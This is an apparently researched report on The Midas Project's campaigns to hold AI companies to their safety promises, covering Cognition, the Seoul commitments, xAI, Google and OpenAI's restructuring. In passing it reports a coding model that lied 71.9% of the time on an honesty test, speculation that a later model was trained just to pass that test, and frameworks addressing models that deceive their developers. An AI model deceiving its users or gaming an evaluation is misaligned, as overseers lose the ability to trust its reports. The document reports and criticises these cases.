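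Johnston hoped to use another $119,000 to hire a co-founder and a campaigner and to pay someone to improve the group's websites, which he had built himself. He thought a second full-time employee would make the most difference, and an extra $30,000 would have been enough to hire one.

### Pressure as a substitute for regulation

*Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) based its case for the group on a market failure. It argued that AI companies were in an arms race that made even the most careful of them cut corners. It said consumers broadly agreed that the risks were serious and that the industry should slow down, but this opinion had little to do with their everyday use of AI products. Consumers who wanted safer AI also lacked a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can settle on without consulting each other, such as the cage-free label for shoppers who dislike caged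 eggs.

Regulation is the usual remedy for a market failure, and Johnston considered it the most promising one for AI too. But governments were moving slowly, and nobody knew exactly which safeguards would be most useful. In the meantime, companies would mostly decide for themselves which to adopt. He hoped campaigns could push them into a "race to the top", in which they would compete for the public's trust by adopting better safeguards. He thought the egg campaigns had started such a race simply by connecting people's existing disapproval of cages with the eggs at their local fast-food chain.

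Johnston also pointed to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which public opposition had held back even though companies stood to earn a great deal from them. He thought the protesters had probably gone further than was good for society, and he wondered whether AI campaigners were making the same mistake. He thought they were not, because AI seemed to him uniquely dangerous, but he left that to be judged in hindsight.

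These examples are partial evidence against his 2023 concern that a company with enough to gain would put up with bad publicity. They are weaker support for voluntary safeguards, because governments imposed many of the restrictions in both cases.

Johnston was a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, which wanted a halt to the most advanced AI development. The Midas Project had the more modest aim of picking out the least responsible companies and pressing them to catch up with the rest of the industry. Johnston contrasted this approach with that of activists who dismissed companies' safety policies as public relations, and of those who would accept nothing less than a global moratorium.

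The choice followed from his criticism of ControlAI's advertisements, because a company could end this kind of campaign by publishing a safety policy. In late 2024 he still thought ControlAI was pushing companies' incentives in the wrong direction.

### Why Cognition

Cognition started in late 2023, and by June 2024 investors valued it at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, could browse the web and write and run code largely on its own. Johnston acknowledged in a footnote that some of the company's marketing had turned out to be misleading, but he believed well-informed people still considered Devin very capable and high-risk.

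Before going public, he emailed Cognition to ask about its safety policies and got no answer. He used the lack of a reply much as The Humane League had, telling readers in his announcement that Cognition had published nothing about whether or how it assessed risks and would not reply when asked.

The Midas Project asked Cognition for an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy", or safety framework, explaining how it tested Devin for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The standard was very new. Sixteen companies, not including Cognition, had promised such policies at a summit in Seoul only the month before, and most had yet to publish one.

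Pointing to an industry standard got around Johnston's earlier worry about vague demands, because campaigners could now ask a company to do what larger companies in the industry were doing. But the request was still much looser than a cage-free pledge. The announcement did not specify which dangers Cognition should test for, who should do the testing or what result should delay a release. In the later funding appeal, Johnston described the campaign as a call for Cognition to carry out dangerous capability tests. This is slightly different from asking it to publish a policy, since a company can do either one without doing much of the other.

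The campaign ran mostly online. Supporters could sign a petition, post about Cognition on Twitter, or pick a task from the group's "action hub", a website with around 60 users by late 2024. When a reader without social media accounts asked how to help, Johnston mentioned emailing and phoning particular stakeholders, and the site already listed one such task. His announcement did not mention street protests. The Humane League's protests had also been small, but its volunteers could stand outside a company's front door. Johnston wrote that the group planned to continue the campaign until it won.

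### A company that built on other companies' models

One reader of the announcement thought Johnston had picked the wrong kind of company. As far as the reader knew, Cognition took other developers' models, perhaps trained them a little further, and added software that let them act as agents, but did not train its own large models. The reader guessed that any extra training used less than about 1% of the computing power used to train the original models.

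The reader gave three reasons to leave such companies until later:

- Much of the danger from AI systems that secretly work against their makers would come from the big developers' use of their own models for AI research.
- A company like Cognition would probably be bought or become irrelevant once the big developers built their own research agents.
- It was unclear whether better agent software made the world safer or more dangerous in the first place.

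Johnston largely agreed that the big developers mattered more, though he had not thought much about the third reason. His main constraint was the group's size. The developers of the largest models were among the biggest companies in the world, and he expected campaigns against larger targets to take more resources to win. Cognition made a high-risk product, was far behind on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". He cited the early foie gras campaigns as his model, although he wanted to move faster because AI left less time.

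Cognition's later documents at least partly support the reader's description. In November 2025 the company added a notice to its terms that customers might also have to follow the rules of the outside companies that supplied the models. The prediction that Cognition would soon be bought or fade away looks weaker, because in January 2026 it was still publishing terms under its own name and had a second product, Windsurf.

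Another difficulty was that the policies Cognition was supposed to copy came from a different kind of business. Much of a safety framework concerns when a developer will stop training a model or tighten the security around it, and a company that builds on other people's models has fewer such decisions to make. It can still test the finished agent, which may be able to do things the underlying model cannot do alone, and it can hold back a release, so the request made sense for Cognition.

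The comparison with foie gras also somewhat overstates the campaign's strength. A dozen protesters could drive away a noticeable share of a Philadelphia restaurant's customers for an evening. Cognition was small beside Google, but its valuation was about 80,000 times what The Midas Project spent in its first months. The Humane League also preferred targets whose direct rivals had already changed, but Johnston named no other maker of coding agents that had published a safety framework.

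### Can campaigners press a company that sells to businesses?

Another reader doubted that the method would work on a company like Cognition. The reader had the impression that animal campaigns had only worked on companies that sold to the public, whereas a coding agent seemed more like a product for other businesses.

Johnston replied that animal groups had been most successful with caterers, which sell to institutions. A caterer has fewer customers than a restaurant chain, but each is worth far more, so it notices when campaigners persuade even one university or hospital to move a contract worth millions of dollars to a competitor with higher standards. The public still mattered, because universities and hospitals knew that their students and patients cared how animals were treated. He thought something similar might happen in the technology industry.

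The reader was not convinced at first and suggested that the real target in those cases was the university or hospital, which does serve the public. Johnston thought this used the word "target" too loosely. The Humane League had published a guide to caterers for the institutions that hired them, but it wanted to change the caterers. Companies that sold to businesses, he said, were "just one degree removed" from public opinion.

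He then cited the Chicken Watch database, which listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. Some of the manufacturers sold their own brands in shops, so they were not really examples of his point, but others clearly sold to businesses. He gave the example of Perdue Farms, a large chicken producer that had made a commitment on the treatment of chickens raised for meat. He did not estimate how many of the 646 commitments came from companies that sold to businesses. The reader accepted the correction.

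Johnston succeeded with food, but it is less clear that the same approach would work with Devin. Students who eat in a university's dining hall can complain to the university, which can change its caterer. Someone who uses a bank's app is unlikely to know which coding agent the bank's programmers used, let alone whether anybody tested it for dangerous capabilities. The Humane League had also spent years on campuses before it approached the caterers' head offices. The Midas Project had no similar presence among the companies that might buy Devin.

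The same reader suspected that AI companies cared less about their public image than food companies did, and more about losing staff to competitors and about new regulation. If so, campaigners should focus more on employees, regulators and investors. The reader offered this as a quick thought, without evidence, and Johnston said he agreed with much of it.

Appealing to employees also carried a risk. Later that year, Johnston listed the strongest arguments against funding his group, including that its campaigns might polarise AI company employees and turn them against safety concerns. Food campaigners faced less of this risk because they did not depend on a restaurant's staff to work out how to keep hens in better conditions.

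### An organisation without a team page

A third reader could not tell from the group's website who worked for it, who funded it or even whether it was a charity, so the reader could not rule out that a competitor of Cognition was behind the campaign.

Johnston pointed out that he had posted the announcement under his own name and that American charities must publish details of their finances every year. He said he had left the team off the website because campaigning groups usually do, citing the animal charities and Greenpeace. He also wanted to protect contributors, since the work might make powerful enemies, or at least annoy the people on Twitter who want AI developed as fast as possible. He was open to adding a page about the group's leaders but thought it was too early while he was still recruiting them.

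Another commenter objected that the groups he named were old and well known, while a new one had to earn trust. The commenter added that anyone who wished the team harm could find them with a minute's searching, and that policymakers would want to know whom they were dealing with. Nobody answered this comment. It seems right, because a group that demands openness from companies is in a weak position if it looks secretive itself. Still, Johnston's worry about powerful enemies had some basis. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that in 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas to ask several nonprofit critics for the names of everyone who had ever funded them.

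### What Cognition published

Cognition published its first acceptable use policy on 4 September 2024, just under twelve weeks after the campaign began. Johnston considered the policy a response to the campaign, but he did not think the campaign had been strong enough.

Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the current version, does not meet what the Midas Project asked for. It restricts what customers may do with the company's products. They may not write malware, launch attacks that overload a website, send spam, impersonate other people or build a competitor. Cognition may suspend anyone who breaks the rules, and it accepts no liability to other users for the breach. The policy contains no tests of what Devin can do and sets no level of danger at which Cognition would hold back a release.

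The original version was probably not much different. Cognition lists only two changes since 2024: the notice about outside models and an extension to cover more than one product.

Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) is a separate page that gives an email address for reporting security flaws in the company's software. It was last updated on 29 January 2025, and it is unclear when it first appeared. Cognition promises to acknowledge each report within 48 hours and to fix the problems it confirms, and it asks people not to disclose a flaw publicly until it is fixed. Many software companies have such a page. It helps to protect Devin from attackers, whereas the campaign was about what Devin itself might be able to do, including in the hands of a customer.

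So there is no evidence that the campaign won a concession. The acceptable use policy did address one of Johnston's complaints, that Cognition had no safety policies of any kind, but the campaign had asked for a policy based on testing. Johnston's account from late 2024 does not mention such a policy, and neither of Cognition's two documents contains one.

It is also uncertain whether the campaign influenced Cognition's acceptable use policy. The timing fits, and awkward emails about misuse might well have prompted the company to publish rules. But Cognition was also preparing to sell Devin more widely, and by early 2025 its website advertised the product as generally available. Software companies usually set rules for customers before taking on many of them.

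Neither document mentions The Midas Project. In the egg campaigns, by contrast, the head of the producers' trade association complained that activists were driving the change. Without a similar statement from Cognition, Johnston's claim rests on the order of events. The policy also took little effort to write, and by his own rule about when companies give in, a company might take such a step under very little pressure, or none.

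Johnston wrote that the group did not have a strong record of changing how AI companies governed themselves or assessed risks. He called this, along with the possible harm to relations with companies' staff, probably the strongest argument against funding it. He blamed the weak record on the group's small size. In his view, companies do not take a threat to their reputation seriously until a campaign reaches critical mass, so a small campaign may achieve nothing even if a larger one would succeed.

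That may well be true, and The Humane League's early history gives it some support. But it is hard to disprove, because any failed campaign can be blamed on being too small. Johnston did say that without signs of clear impact he would consider closing the group or changing its strategy, and that he might prefer closing it to running it indefinitely at its current size.

### The other campaigns of 2024

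The Midas Project also worked with partners on two other efforts that year. It helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original commitments to safety and to its nonprofit mission. This may have been *OpenAI stop cutting corners and deprioritizing safety* (2024), which appeared on Change.org on 21 May. That petition called on OpenAI to adopt a more detailed and binding safety framework, free former employees from promises not to criticise it, stop lobbying to weaken regulation, and accept legal liability for harm caused by its products. An egg campaign would have made only one of these demands. Johnston told readers in June that the group was doing less on OpenAI than on Cognition.

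The group's other effort, with Accountable Tech, concerned political deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of politicians. Accountable Tech campaigns against large technology companies over more immediate harms. The joint effort was probably the letter described in Accountable Tech's *40 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024), written after Elon Musk shared a video with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Accountable Tech's *No Deepfakes for Democracy Letter* targeted Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. Among other things, it asked them to give researchers and journalists information on how deceptive election deepfakes spread and what the companies did about them. Because dozens of organisations backed the letter, The Midas Project could claim only a small part of the credit for anything the companies did in response.

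In June 2024 The Midas Project described itself as an organisation that used public advocacy to encourage companies to govern themselves better. It now calls itself a watchdog that monitors technology companies and counters "corporate propaganda". It still says it will mobilise employees and customers against a company that falls short, but its home page does not list the Cognition campaign among its initiatives. During 2024 Johnston also built a website that recorded changes to AI companies' safety policies, work that did not depend on the companies answering his emails.

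## Tracking promises: the Seoul Tracker and the Watchtower, 2025

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Egg campaigners had to win a pledge themselves before they could check whether a company kept it, but here the two governments had already obtained the pledges. By contrast, the Midas Project spent much of 2024 asking Cognition for a similar document and did not get one.

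The group keeps two public records of such promises. The Seoul Tracker grades the sixteen companies on their Seoul commitments. The Watchtower logs what AI companies have promised and how they later edit or break those promises. Campaigners can use both to choose a target and justify their demands, but neither is a corporate campaign by itself, because a bad grade doesn't bring protests or lose a company customers.

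### What the companies promised in Seoul

The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

The full text, which appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered promises. In the first five, the companies undertook to:

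1. assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout development, including before release;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it;
3. explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds;
4. set out what they would do if a model crossed a threshold, and in the extreme case not develop or release the model at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

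The other three promises were about accountability. Companies would make particular people responsible for the work, report publicly on its progress, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it.

A promise not to build a model at all is a strong one for a voluntary agreement. But each company would choose its own thresholds and could keep details from the public if they were commercially sensitive enough. It could also change its approach later, as long as it announced the change and gave reasons. So a company that weakened its framework might still be keeping its word, but only if it did so openly.

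*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the agreement. It also said that people knew Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not, but hardly anyone paid attention to what the plans contained or whether the companies followed them.

### Sixteen report cards

The Midas Project launched the Seoul Tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the promise fell due. Johnston announced it on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. Each company gets an American-style letter grade, where F is a fail. The grade reflects how good the company's policy is on paper and, where there is evidence, whether the company has carried it out. The Midas Project says the tracker covers "five key components", which are probably the five promises listed above.

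Nine days later The Midas Project (2025) summarised the results in a press release. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six organisations got an F, and ten of the sixteen had missed at least one part of the promise. All the thresholds were vague and incomplete, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft. The group gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic some credit for addressing the dangers that worried experts most, such as help with biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

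The six F grades probably went to the companies that had published no framework. METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and keeps a list of them. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed no framework for Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. These six presumably had nothing suitable in February either. That leaves four companies that had published something but still fell short, including Meta and xAI.

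Meta's case shows how this could happen. The company released its framework the week before the deadline, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it alongside other developers' policies. Checked against the five promises in order, the framework explains when Meta would test its models and how it would avoid underestimating them. It also sets thresholds, but only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses a threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could decide that a dangerous model was acceptable because other tools offered the same help.

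The third promise, on safeguards, was the weakest part. Meta would protect a dangerous model from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought the words "commercially practicable" made the promise meaningless. He wrote that with such a qualification, Meta could just as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asked. Meta was firmer on the fourth promise, committing to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and it could not reduce the danger. It also had a process for updating the framework, which is at least part of the fifth promise. A reader who cared mainly about the fourth promise might reasonably have graded Meta higher than one who cared mainly about the third.

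Google's framework, from the same week, had a different escape clause, under which Google might adopt its safeguards only if other developers adopted similar ones. Google's reason was that protecting one company's model does little good if a rival's equally dangerous model is easy to steal. Johnston replied that he could find nothing in the Seoul text that let a company abandon its promises because others were doing worse. He would have accepted both documents as statements of intent if the companies had labelled them that way.

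When he launched the tracker, Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take". That is good advice about any single grade, but the general finding is better supported, because another group reached a similar one with a more laborious method. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the risk-management group SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They also found low scores, and some companies had weakened their commitments over time.

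Johnston was disappointed with the frameworks. He saw little urgency or rigour, though many people had hoped the frameworks would lead companies to compete to be safer. Another hope was that companies would try different safety practices and lawmakers would pick the best, but the main difference he could see between the policies was how vague they were.

### How to catch a quiet edit

Nobody can spot an unannounced edit without a copy of the old text. Johnston demonstrated this in January 2025 with OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. OpenAI had published the card on 5 December without test results for the finished model, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was the first to write about the omission. OpenAI later added results from a nearly final version.

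Johnston posted a comparison of the old and new cards with every difference marked. OpenAI now acknowledged that outside testers had worked on a slightly different version of o1 from the one it released. It dated one of the additions 19 December, but archived copies showed that the text had appeared between 6 and 7 January. The "last updated" line on the web page still read 5 December. Johnston called these small issues in practice, but it bothered him that OpenAI was already struggling to be open about its tests during what he saw as a dress rehearsal for much more powerful AI.

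Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* project, which began tracking AI companies in November 2025, uses software to check 56 sets of terms from 12 services for changes twice a day. Such software detects every changed comma, but a person still has to work out which changes matter. The Midas Project publishes a written analysis of each important case on the Watchtower, which records when companies break their rules as well as when they rewrite them.

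The analysis can be hard even for someone who reads these policies for a living. Later in 2025, Johnston tried to follow a change in Anthropic's thresholds for models that can do AI research. Anthropic links its thresholds to numbered levels of protection. As far as he could tell, the company had moved a threshold from its 2024 policy up a level, so a model that crossed the next threshold would need only the level 3 protections Anthropic already had in place. The company would have to argue in writing that the model was not pursuing its own aims, but it would not have to add any protection against misuse.

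Johnston called this a rough sketch of his understanding and said parts of the policy still confused him. He would have liked a lower threshold, so that Anthropic could practise before its models could replace whole teams of researchers. A log of only the new numbering would have left all of this out.

### The promises missing from Anthropic's website

The Midas Project's best-known find concerned older promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The companies agreed, among other things, to test their systems before release, guard them against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. In *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden administration called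 the commitments only a first step towards binding rules.

In November 2024 Anthropic opened a web page to track its promises, listing 72 from the 16 months since the White House announcement. Its policy chief said the company wanted to "walk the walk when you talk the talk" (Swift, 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*).

In early March 2025, The Midas Project reported on X that the White House commitments had disappeared from the page. The missing text included promises to share information with the rest of the industry about managing risks, and to research bias and discrimination. Separate commitments on AI-generated images of sexual abuse were still there.

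The deletion looked political because President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies had been removing language about diversity from their websites. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) mentioned only the bias research in its headline, although Anthropic had removed other promises too.

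Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in The Midas Project's thread that the company had not meant to remove the commitments and was working on a fix. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote, adding that Anthropic still followed the commitments.

Clark may well have been right about the substance. Nothing The Midas Project found suggested that Anthropic had stopped testing its models or studying bias. The episode did show that promises could disappear without announcement from a page set up to track them, and that a very small group could get a public answer from a co-founder within days. Cognition had never answered Johnston's emails, but Anthropic had more to lose from looking careless because it had built much of its reputation on safety.

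It is unclear whether the fix ever restored the text. Anthropic last updated the page on 23 July 2026. The page now lists related commitments under each area of the company's work, including the Seoul commitments, the G7 countries' international code of conduct and the White House commitments on sexual-abuse images. It does not list the general White House commitments of July 2023.

Anthropic now offers archived copies of the page for each half-year, starting with the first half of 2025. The company's servers also hold the version from before the deletion, dated 19 November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). These copies make it easier for outsiders to catch any later deletion, which is arguably more valuable than the missing paragraph. The archive starts with the half-year in which The Midas Project complained, but Anthropic could have had other reasons for keeping one.

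### xAI's limit on lying and Google's unannounced model

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft framework when the Seoul deadline arrived, and much of the draft consisted of placeholders. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final version and missed that too. The Midas Project pointed this out, and the news reached the technology press, including Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI published a fuller framework in August, six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after its own.

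In its new framework, xAI made an unusually specific promise not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a standard test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project's newsletter, that xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. She argues that a coding model may be more dangerous if it lies, since it can act with less supervision. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

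That last score, one point under xAI's limit, is hard to interpret. The limit may have led xAI to make the model more honest, as intended, or xAI may have trained the model until it just passed this particular test.

Google's case, from February 2026, depended on what counts as a new model. Google had promised to run new safety tests whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

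The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done extra safety tests and that the model had passed. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public used it for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one. The inference is plausible, but it rests on the timing and the jump in scores, and it contradicts Google's account.

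### Why twelve companies had frameworks

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and NVIDIA, joined later. The table shows which of the sixteen had met three of the main demands from Seoul, according to METR's reading of the documents.

| Original signatory | Sets capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
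|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework counted | No framework counted | No framework counted |

Six companies meet all three demands. In February, The Midas Project also thought that six companies had covered every part of the promise, but the two lists differ because it put Meta among the companies that fell short. METR recorded whether a framework contained each element, while the Seoul Tracker also judged how good it was.

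Judging by the dates, the Seoul Tracker had very little to do with these documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety plans when the Seoul summit met. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks, more than half of the twelve frameworks first appeared in 2025. METR had already counted twelve in March 2025, so at least seven companies must have published within about three months, on either side of the February deadline. The tracker came out on the day of the deadline, too late to prompt any framework published before then.

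The count stopped rising after March. The six companies that had probably received an F in February still had no framework in December that METR would count. If bad grades could shame companies into publishing, they should have worked most easily on these six, since almost any serious document would have been an improvement.

The promise to the two governments, which had a fixed deadline, explains the rush much better. Meta had published no framework before Seoul and released one the week before the deadline. Even so, eight of the eventual twenty signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That is a compliance rate of 60%, compared with 92% for cage-free pledges that had fallen due, even though writing a document costs far less than rebuilding a barn.

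Johnston's rule of thumb, which weighs what a company loses by complying against what it loses by holding out, helps explain the holdouts. Writing a framework takes little effort, but a company that few people associate with dangerous AI may lose nothing by ignoring a report card. The Humane League could follow up a bad listing with protests, but no such campaign followed the F grades.

New laws came too late to explain the rush, though they may explain why companies have kept their frameworks since. California and New York now require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar duties for companies that sign it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said was to comply with California's law, SB 53. No company has said it published anything because of the Seoul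 Tracker.

The strongest example of The Midas Project's influence is xAI. The group drew attention to the missed deadline in May, reporters repeated the point, and xAI published a much fuller framework in August. However, xAI had promised the document twice before anyone complained, and by August lawmakers were also taking an interest in such frameworks. The publicity may have sped up publication by weeks or months, but it is less likely that xAI would have published nothing without it.

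### Better documents or better conduct

Grading documents rewards the company that writes the best one. This is useful up to a point, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a rule it has never written down. Pham, The Midas Project's programme manager, wanted to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they did not keep. Showing that some frameworks are nearly empty already serves that purpose.

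A weakness of the Watchtower is that it is hardest on the companies that write the clearest rules. xAI named a test and set a numerical limit, so anyone could see when it released a model that exceeded it. Meta promised whatever security was commercially practicable, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove it had broken that promise. If companies get bad publicity only for visibly breaking their rules, their lawyers will prefer rules like Meta's. Johnston made a similar point in 2023, when he criticised advertisements that attacked companies for publishing safety policies.

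The Seoul Tracker partly corrects for this, because it marks companies down for vagueness. A company has to make specific commitments to get a good grade, and then keep them to stay off the Watchtower. The two trackers would work well together if companies cared about both. So far, breaking a numerical commitment has led to a news story, while vagueness has led only to a low letter grade on a website.

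Companies' conduct is also harder to check than their text. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had done best at marking AI-generated content and worst at protecting their models from theft. Anyone can look for a watermark, but only the company and perhaps a few auditors can inspect its security. Companies may have worked on marking content first because the public could see it, though watermarks also cost less than security against a foreign government.

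The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also tries to assess what companies do as well as what they write. It asks a panel of reviewers to grade them in six areas. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first in five areas and OpenAI first in the sixth, risk assessment, because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Mistral came last, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and failed overall, even though it had a full framework by then.

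The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic published its change in a new version of its scaling policy in February 2026. Because such a retreat is already public, a tracker can record it but can hardly expose it. The Seoul text also lets companies revise their approach if they explain why.

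Gallagher concludes that companies should not write the standards by which others judge them. She compares AI with accounting, where an independent board writes the rules, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check companies against the rules. If an auditor checks a company against a hollow framework, the company will pass. Her aim is more ambitious than Johnston's original one. The Midas Project began by asking companies to govern themselves better, but its own records had since given it good reason to doubt that they would.

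### Whether the trackers are still running

Johnston planned to keep the Seoul Tracker up to date "for the foreseeable future" as companies released and revised their frameworks. The Midas Project still featured it on its home page in March 2026, but the introduction there described the deadline as having just arrived, thirteen months after it had passed, and still put the number of signatories at sixteen when there were twenty. There is little sign that the group was regrading companies regularly.

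The Watchtower was more active. The Midas Project was still adding cases to it in February 2026, and in the spring Gallagher was still directing readers there for full analyses of what xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had done. Every release gives the Watchtower new edits and broken rules to log, whereas the Seoul Tracker graded companies on a single deadline and became less interesting once it had passed.

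## The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, and the subpoenas, 2025

The Midas Project's largest campaign was about who would control OpenAI. The group's trackers covered many companies, but in the summer of 2025 it concentrated on OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to object to the plan, and nobody had held that kind of power over Cognition.

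### What OpenAI wanted to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary had a legal duty to the mission, and no investor could earn more than 100 times their original stake. Profits above that cap were meant to benefit the public.

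In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After a backlash, OpenAI said on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, thought the new version left most of the problem unsolved. That version openly dropped the profit caps, and unless OpenAI added further protections, the company's leaders would also lose their duty to put the charitable purpose ahead of profit. Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups, appealed separately to the attorneys general.

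### The OpenAI Files

On 18 June 2025 The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project, another American group that monitors large technology companies, published *The OpenAI Files*, an interactive website that would fill about 50 pages. The site draws on company disclosures, lawsuits, open letters and press reports. It brings together much that news outlets had already covered as separate stories, according to *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*.

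The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) counts more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The research also included confidential conversations with former employees and others close to the company.

The method, like the Watchtower's, was to put old statements next to new ones and link to the originals. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was committed to its mission "legally and personally" and that the mission came before investors' returns. In December 2024 it described a company that would balance the public benefit with the interests of shareholders and others.

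The Files' main finding on governance was that investors had pushed for the restructuring, the sort of influence the original structure existed to prevent. OpenAI had admitted that some of its funding depended on structural changes, including unlimited returns. The Files also warned that the nonprofit might keep control in name while its board lost the authority to hold the company to its mission.

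Three board members, including the chair, Bret Taylor, had possible conflicts of interest because they ran businesses that were customers of OpenAI or stood to gain from its commercial activity. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* later used the Files as its source on this point.

The findings on leadership mostly concerned Sam Altman, the chief executive. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had said much the same. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Files also covered agreements that barred former staff for life from criticising OpenAI. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares worth millions of dollars.

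The people quoted had worked closely with Altman, and readers could check most of the quotations. But the site describes itself as a collection of concerns, so readers can't tell from it how widely other employees shared them. In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs The Tech Oversight Project, went further than the quotations and accused Altman of repeatedly lying to board members and of self-dealing.

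The two groups wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first, hold its leaders to a higher standard and accept stronger oversight. Like the 2024 petition against OpenAI, this was a long list of demands, and the company could have accepted any one and still faced the rest. The Files worked better as a source for journalists, and outlets including Fortune (2025) covered them.

### Seven questions for OpenAI

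The open letter that followed on 4 August asked for much less. The Midas Project organised it with EyesOnOpenAI and the lead authors of Not For Private Gain. According to Encode (2025), whose general counsel was one of those authors, the letter put seven questions to OpenAI on these subjects:

1. its legal duty to put the charitable mission first;
2. whether the nonprofit would lose power;
3. the financial conflicts of the nonprofit's board members;
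4. the caps on investors' profits;
5. whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI;
6. its commitment to its charter, a statement of principles;
7. the nonprofit's operating agreement with the commercial subsidiary.

More than 100 prominent people and organisations signed at the start, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Oliver Hart, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the actor Stephen Fry. More than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members also signed. Futurism highlighted Helen Toner, who as a board member had tried to remove Altman in November 2023. The Midas Project later put the total at more than 10,000 signatures.

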